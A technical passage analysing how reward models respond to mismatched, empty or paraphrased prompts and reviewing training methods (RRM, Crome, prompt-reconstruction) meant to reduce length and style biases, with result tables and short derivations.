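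A reward model that ignored the prompt would score 50% on pairs and 25% on the best of four, but so would one that scored at random. The benchmark can distinguish them by measuring how often a model ranks the responses the same way for all three phrasings of a prompt. This would be 100% for a model that ignored the prompt and about 0.2% for one that ranked at random. RM-Mistral-7B scores 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on the best of four. One of the eight conventional reward models kept its ranking in only 0.6% of cases. If that was RM-Mistral-7B, its scores were close to random, perhaps because of a fault in the setup.

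Ties count as wrong, so accuracy can fall below 50% without any preference for the wrong style. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asked to rate each response separately from 1 to 10, scored 30%. With so few possible ratings, many comparisons probably ended in ties.

Accuracy also gives a lower limit on how often a model's choice changed. Take two responses and the two prompts written for them. Let $R$ be the share of such cases in which the model is right under both prompts and $W$ the share in which it is wrong under both. In the remaining cases it prefers the same response each time and is right once. Leaving ties aside,

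$$\text{accuracy}=R+\tfrac12(1-R-W)=\tfrac12(1+R-W).$$

Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B has the highest accuracy, 70.0%, so $R-W$ is 0.40 and the model must have changed its choice in at least 40% of cases. The table compares four models that appear in both studies, although the studies may have used different versions of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

| Reward model | Score drop under random prompts | Pair accuracy on RMGAP | Best of four on RMGAP | Least possible share of changed choices |
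|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 70.0% | 49.2% | 40% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 67.3% | 45.3% | 35% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.60 | 64.7% | 42.1% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 62.7% | 39.3% | 25% |

The Tulu model comes last on both measures, but the order of the other three is reversed, so the model whose scores fell most under a wrong prompt ranks third at changing its choice when the prompt requires it. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison shows why a large score drop can't replace a test of choices.

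All four models changed their choices far more often than the 11% that Cai and colleagues measured after emptying the prompt. They are also stronger models, so the different prompts may not be the only cause. Even so, a default preference might determine a model's choices when the prompt is uninformative but not when it clearly calls for something else. High agreement in an empty-prompt test would then reveal the default but overstate its effect on the model's choices in normal use.

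Paraphrasing the prompt also changes some choices, even though the meaning stays the same. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked all four responses identically under the three phrasings in 58% of cases. In the other 42%, at least one ranking differed. The smallest possible difference is a swap of two neighbouring responses under one phrasing. That ranking then differs from each of the other two on one of the six pairs, so on average one pair order in nine changes between two phrasings. Rephrasing the prompt therefore changed at least about 4.7% of the model's pairwise choices (42% ÷ 9). Some of the changes in an empty-prompt test may also come from the new wording rather than the loss of the question. However, the responses in this benchmark are meant to be equally good, so their order may be easier to change than that of ordinary pairs.

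Larger language models did not solve the problem. When asked to rank the four responses together, Qwen3-235B ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly and identified the best of the four 49.3% of the time, about the same as the best conventional reward model. But it gave the same ranking for all three phrasings in only 16% of cases.

An accuracy of 70% may also be closer to the practical limit than it looks. The prompts do not name the style they call for, and more than one formal response could suit a request for, say, a precise legal definition. Language models judged whether each prompt favoured its intended response, and people inspected a random 20% of the sets, but there is no figure for how often a person would pick the intended response. The test may also be too easy in one way, because the prompts were written with the responses in view. They may repeat some of the responses' vocabulary,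 and a model could gain accuracy by matching words.

The published results don't show whether the remaining mistakes come from a preference for length. The benchmark could test this, because its responses range from an average of 528 tokens for the tersest to 1,117 for the most verbose. As with Cai and colleagues' rewritten pairs, accuracy would have to be reported separately for prompts that match the longer response and prompts that match the shorter one, since overall accuracy can't reveal such a preference.

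## Training reward models on mismatched prompts

Mismatched prompts can also serve as training examples. Liu and colleagues use them this way in RRM ("robust reward model", ICLR 2025), which keeps the original pairs and adds new ones containing responses to other prompts. By contrast, response-conditioned training compares two prompts for one response, and Mao and colleagues' selective method postpones pairs with large prompt-free gaps.

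No annotator has judged the new pairs, so Liu and colleagues label them by rule. If only one response was written for the prompt, they label it as preferred, and if neither was, they label the pair as a tie. The original pairs, in which both responses were written for the prompt, keep the annotators' labels.

### Fourteen new comparisons for each prompt

A dataset might have three prompts, which ask how to descale a kettle, why leaves change colour and how to say "good night" in Spanish. Each prompt has a chosen and a rejected response. Placing all six responses under the kettle prompt gives 15 pairs.

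| Pair under the kettle prompt | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected kettle responses | 1 (original) | Chosen response wins |
| Chosen kettle response and a borrowed one | 4 | Kettle response wins |
| Rejected kettle response and a borrowed one | 4 | Kettle response wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

The other two prompts also gain 14 pairs each. In a larger dataset, shuffling the examples twice matches each prompt with responses from two others.

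Two of the six ties keep an original pair of responses together, such as the two leaf responses under the kettle prompt. The swapped-prompt test scores this kind of pair. RRM's target for such a pair is a 50% chance of winning for each response.

Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 preference pairs, which would yield 9.8 million new ones. They trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept those where its predicted probability was at least 0.2 away from the target. The final training set had 2.4 million pairs, including the original 700,000, so the ordinary model missed its target by at least 0.2 on about 1.7 million of the 4.9 million new pairs it was run on, or about a third. They do not report how many of these misses were on pairs whose target was a tie. Misses on ties would show that the model preferred one off-topic response to another, while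 misses on the other new pairs would mean that it was too unsure which response belonged to the prompt, or picked the wrong one.

Their reward model is a pairwise one, which reads the prompt and both responses together and estimates the probability that the first response is better. In a model that scores each response separately, the usual loss for a tie is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}}=-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta r)+\log\sigma(-\Delta r)\big],$$

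which is lowest when the reward gap $\Delta r$ is zero.

### Results with RRM

With Gemma-2-9b-it, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, RRM raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 80.61% to 84.15%. Accuracy rose by 14 points on Chat Hard and 5 on safety, but fell by 4 on reasoning and 1 on ordinary chat.

Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best and worst of five Gemma responses to each prompt, then trained Gemma on these pairs with DPO. The table compares the resulting language models. MT-Bench is a two-turn conversation test scored out of 10, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are against GPT-4.

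| Reward model used for DPO | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate, as measured | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| RRM without ties | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

RRM raised the adjusted win rate by 19 points but the unadjusted one by only 2, so most of the adjusted gain comes from achieving a similar win rate with shorter responses. ODIN, which corrects only for length, raised the adjusted win rate by about three quarters as much.

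Leaving out the ties made almost no difference to the language model, so the pairs with one on-topic response must account for nearly all of the improvement. The chosen response is longer in about 60% of the original pairs. In the eight new pairs that have a winner, the winner and loser are each equally likely to be a chosen or a rejected response, so the longer one wins about half the time. Across all nine pairs, the longer response wins $(0.6+8\times0.5)/9$, or about 51%, of the time. The later filtering would change the exact figure, but the calculation suggests that the new pairs help by making length almost useless for predicting the winner.

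To test another artifact, Liu and colleagues added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to a random 10% of chosen responses before training. They then sampled 8 or 64 Gemma responses to each test prompt, added the same words to between 5% and 50% of them, and counted how often each reward model picked a response with the prefix. RRM picked such responses less often than the ordinary model. In a second experiment, they added bold type and an emoji to the training data, and RRM again picked fewer responses with the emoji than the ordinary model did.

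### Two off-topic responses

If a prompt asks how to descale a kettle and both borrowed responses are about leaves, a tie seems reasonable because neither helps. A tie is harder to justify if both responses give a child's dose of a painkiller and one dose is ten times too high, because that response could injure a reader. One off-topic response may also be clearer or more accurate than the other.

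Liu and colleagues concede in an appendix that labelling a safe and an unsafe response as a tie could cause unwanted behaviour. The rule for pairs with one on-topic response has a similar problem, because it can label an unsafe rejected response as better than a harmless borrowed one. They suggest filtering out such pairs with a safety model, or having an AI model check the labels against rules on safety, style and factuality, but leave both to future work.

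In the earlier notation, a tie under an unrelated prompt $x'$ requires

$$b(y_1)-b(y_2)+c(x',y_1)-c(x',y_2)=0.$$

If neither response fits $x'$ at all, the two $c$ terms should be about equal, so $b$ must be equal for both too. The rule therefore penalises every difference in $b$, whether it reflects length, grammar or a dangerous error.

Whether a high agreement rate is a fault depends on whether two off-topic responses should always tie. If they should, an ideal reward model has no preference under a swapped prompt. Forced to choose, it would match its original choice about half the time, and the 88% that Cai and colleagues measured would be far too high. But if one response is better under any prompt in 40% of pairs, for example because the other contains a serious error, an ideal model would keep its choice in all of those pairs and in half of the rest, for an agreement rate of 70%. A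 rate of 88% would still be too high, but by much less. Nobody has measured how many of the OpenAssistant pairs have a response that is better under any prompt.

RewardBench might show whether the rules damage judgements of safety, but the results conflict. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, RRM raised safety accuracy from 78.5% to 83.9% with the 9-billion-parameter model and left it at 72.7% with a 2-billion-parameter one. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues trained six RRM models to compare with their own method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025). Safety accuracy rose in four and fell in two, and the larger fall was from 77.5% to 74.7%.

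Lu and colleagues found much larger drops when they reproduced RRM, from 89.7% to 81.0% with a 9-billion-parameter model and from 83.2% to 68.9% with a 2-billion-parameter one. They scored responses separately and penalised the square of the reward gap in ties. This penalty grows much faster with the gap than the usual tie loss, which may have made the model suppress more of $b$. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the ties, so the rule that lets an unsafe response beat an off-topic one could also have caused the drops.

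### Whether artifacts lose their influence

Liu and colleagues also claim to prove that training on the added pairs removes the influence of artifacts. Their proof uses a causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. The contextual signal, their term for how much better one response serves the prompt, depends on both the prompt and the two responses. Artifacts, such as length, bold type and stock phrases, depend only on the responses. An arrow runs from the contextual signal to the preference label, and the question is whether another runs from the artifacts to the label.

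Ordinary preference data can't always show whether the second arrow, from artifacts to the label, exists. If the response that serves the prompt better is always the longer one, the labels are the same with or without that arrow. Without it, the artifacts should give no further information about the winner once the contextual signal is known. The added pairs meet this condition because the rules for labeling them don't depend on length or style. Liu and colleagues conclude that the arrow would contradict the training data.

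The proof does not account for the original pairs, which stay in the training set with the annotators' labels. If annotators favoured the longer of two equally relevant responses, the reward model can still learn that preference from these pairs. For example, a reward model could give zero points to any off-topic response, and 10 points plus 0.01 per word to any on-topic one.

| Pair | Scores | Result |
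|---|---|---|
| On-topic, 200 words; off-topic, 300 words | 12 and 0 | On-topic response wins |
| Off-topic, 300 words; off-topic, 100 words | 0 and 0 | Tie |
| On-topic, 300 words; on-topic, 200 words | 13 and 12 | Longer response has a 73% chance |

This model fits all the added pairs almost perfectly but still has a length bias whenever both responses answer the question. Its preference for length has moved from $b$ to $c$. The swapped-prompt test would produce only ties, even though the bias is fully present in normal use, where a reward model usually compares several on-topic responses.

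Srivastava and colleagues describe this effect when they explain their own ties. If a reward model has wrongly learned to reward bullet points, they write, training on the ties teaches it to reward bullet points "only if the content of the answer is relevant". A model can also keep useful preferences this way. It could still prefer a safe response to an unsafe one when both are on topic, while treating them alike when both are off topic.

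The experiments suggest that RRM reduced the bias among on-topic responses too. When the reward model picked the best of 64 Gemma responses written for the same prompt, the average length of the chosen response was 2,992 characters with the ordinary model and 1,770 with RRM. The planted-prefix test also compared on-topic responses, and the preference for those with the prefix fell. But neither result shows that the bias was gone. Liu and colleagues do not report the average length of all the candidates, so RRM may still have slightly favoured longer ones, and they do not show that the preference for the prefix disappeared.

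### Crome: ties under irrelevant questions

Crome, a method by Srivastava and colleagues, first has the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash list the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Gemini then rewrites responses to make them better or worse in one of these respects. Each rewrite is paired with its original, and the better version is the correct choice.

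Rewriting an answer to make it more accurate may also change its length or layout. To keep the reward model from learning to reward these side effects, Crome takes two answers to one question, puts them under an unrelated question and labels them a tie. In an example from the ICLR 2026 version by Srivastava and colleagues, two accounts of the themes of *The Chances*, a seventeenth-century play, appear under a question about the difference between two standards for connecting electronic devices. Most RRM ties instead pair answers to different questions.

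The training data combined about 60,000 original pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset with filtered additions, for a total about 3.5 times the size of the original set. The table gives results for pairwise models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. reWordBench alters RewardBench examples in ways that should not change the right choice, such as paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks.

| Accuracy | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
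|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome also uses ties under irrelevant questions, but its safety accuracy is almost 10 points higher than with ordinary training. Such ties need not harm safety judgements, then, when the model learns those judgements from other training pairs. Part of Crome's advantage over RRM probably comes from Gemini, whose rewrites add information about quality that the original data lack. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's RewardBench average was 85.2%, still above RRM's.

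An ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a method, shows what the ties contribute. Srivastava and colleagues kept the quality rewrites and varied the ties:

- no ties at all
- ties between two answers under an irrelevant question
- ties between an answer and its paraphrase
- ties between a chosen response and a rejected one that Gemini had rewritten to match its quality while keeping its style
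- equal numbers of the irrelevant-question and matched-quality ties

Every version with ties beat the version without them on average. The irrelevant-question ties did best on RewardBench, and the matched-quality ties did best on reWordBench.

The matched-quality ties address the gap in the proof by Liu and colleagues. Both responses answer the question equally well but differ in style, so a model that rewards style only in on-topic responses gets these pairs wrong. The ties' success on reWordBench, which changes surface features but keeps the original prompt's meaning, fits this explanation. But the ties depend on Gemini matching quality accurately, which Srivastava and colleagues found it did imperfectly, while irrelevant questions need no rewriting.

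Ties also mattered more in this ablation than in the one for RRM, where they had little effect. In RRM, the pairs with one on-topic response had already balanced length and style between winners and losers. Crome has no such pairs, and its rewrites introduce new side effects, so its ties have more to correct.

### Rewarding responses that reveal the prompt

Lu and colleagues train without mismatched prompts. They use the small network described earlier to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response.

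The network's input is 192 active features from each response, extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. A linear formula turns these features into an estimate of the prompt's representation in the language model Llama-3-8B. Lu and colleagues trained the network on 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from different language models. Anything that four differently written responses share is more likely to come from the prompt than from one writer's style. When they used the same total number of responses but only one for each of 80,000 prompts, the network's accuracy at telling original responses from rewrites was 83.3% instead of 87.7%.

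They then add the reconstruction errors $s_c$ and $s_r$ of the chosen and rejected responses to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\Delta r+k(s_c-s_r)\big).$$

If the chosen response reveals the prompt better, $s_c-s_r$ is negative and the model needs a larger reward gap to reach the same loss. If the rejected response reveals it better, the model learns less from the pair. Lu and colleagues show that the ideal solution is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the reconstruction error. This adds a bonus for revealing the prompt but does not change any length preference in $b$.

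The weight $k$ is so large that, in practice, the method may be closer to selecting training pairs than to adding a bonus. For the 9-billion-parameter model, $k$ is 64,000, so if the published errors use the same scale, a difference of 0.001 changes the sum inside $\sigma$ by 64 points. A few points are enough to bring $\sigma$ close to 0 or 1. The model would then learn at nearly full strength from pairs whose chosen response reveals the prompt better, and almost nothing from most of the others.

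| RewardBench accuracy, Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary training | RRM, reproduced | Reconstruction method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.4% | 97.2% | 94.7% |
| Chat Hard | 63.4% | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 89.7% | 81.0% | 88.2% |
| Reasoning | 82.9% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| All pairs | 83.2% | 85.9% | 86.8% |

The 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all pairs was 72.5% with ordinary training, 75.5% with RRM and 74.5% with the reconstruction method. Lu and colleagues chose $k$ using results on RewardBench, so their figures are probably somewhat optimistic. When the 9-billion-parameter model picked the best of eight responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose only from 48.3% to 49.9%, and the unadjusted rate stayed at 41.0%.

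Treating relevance as quality again reduced safety accuracy. To protect safe refusals, the method turns off when the chosen response's error exceeds the rejected one's by more than a set limit. With the limit so high that the method would rarely turn off, the 2-billion-parameter model's safety accuracy was 65.7%, compared with 79.1% at the best setting and 83.2% with ordinary training.

To test for length bias, Lu and colleagues followed Reber and colleagues' method, using a language model to lengthen responses and then shorten the long versions. The ordinary 9-billion-parameter model scored 24.6% on these pairs and the new model scored 48.0%. They do not specify which version counted as correct, so 24.6% could mean a strong preference for either length, but 48.0% is close to indifference. When they compared the lengthened response with one that also drifted off topic, the new model preferred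 the on-topic version 64.2% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary model. Both versions were long, so this is better evidence that the new model is more sensitive to the question. However, a response that repeats the question might also reveal very well what was asked, and they did not test whether the reward model favours such repetition.

### Agreement before and after training

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues report agreement rates under empty or swapped prompts, before or after training. Crome's results on RewardBench, reWordBench and best-of-several selection do not measure agreement either. Elazar and colleagues made this kind of comparison in natural language inference, where training on swapped examples made one model change its answer almost every time.

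For reward models trained on ties, the agreement rate alone could mislead, because a pair could still count as agreement even if its gap had shrunk almost to zero under a swapped prompt. Researchers would also need to report the size of the gaps. To test whether a length bias had merely moved into $c$, they would need pairs of on-topic responses that differ in length but not in quality.
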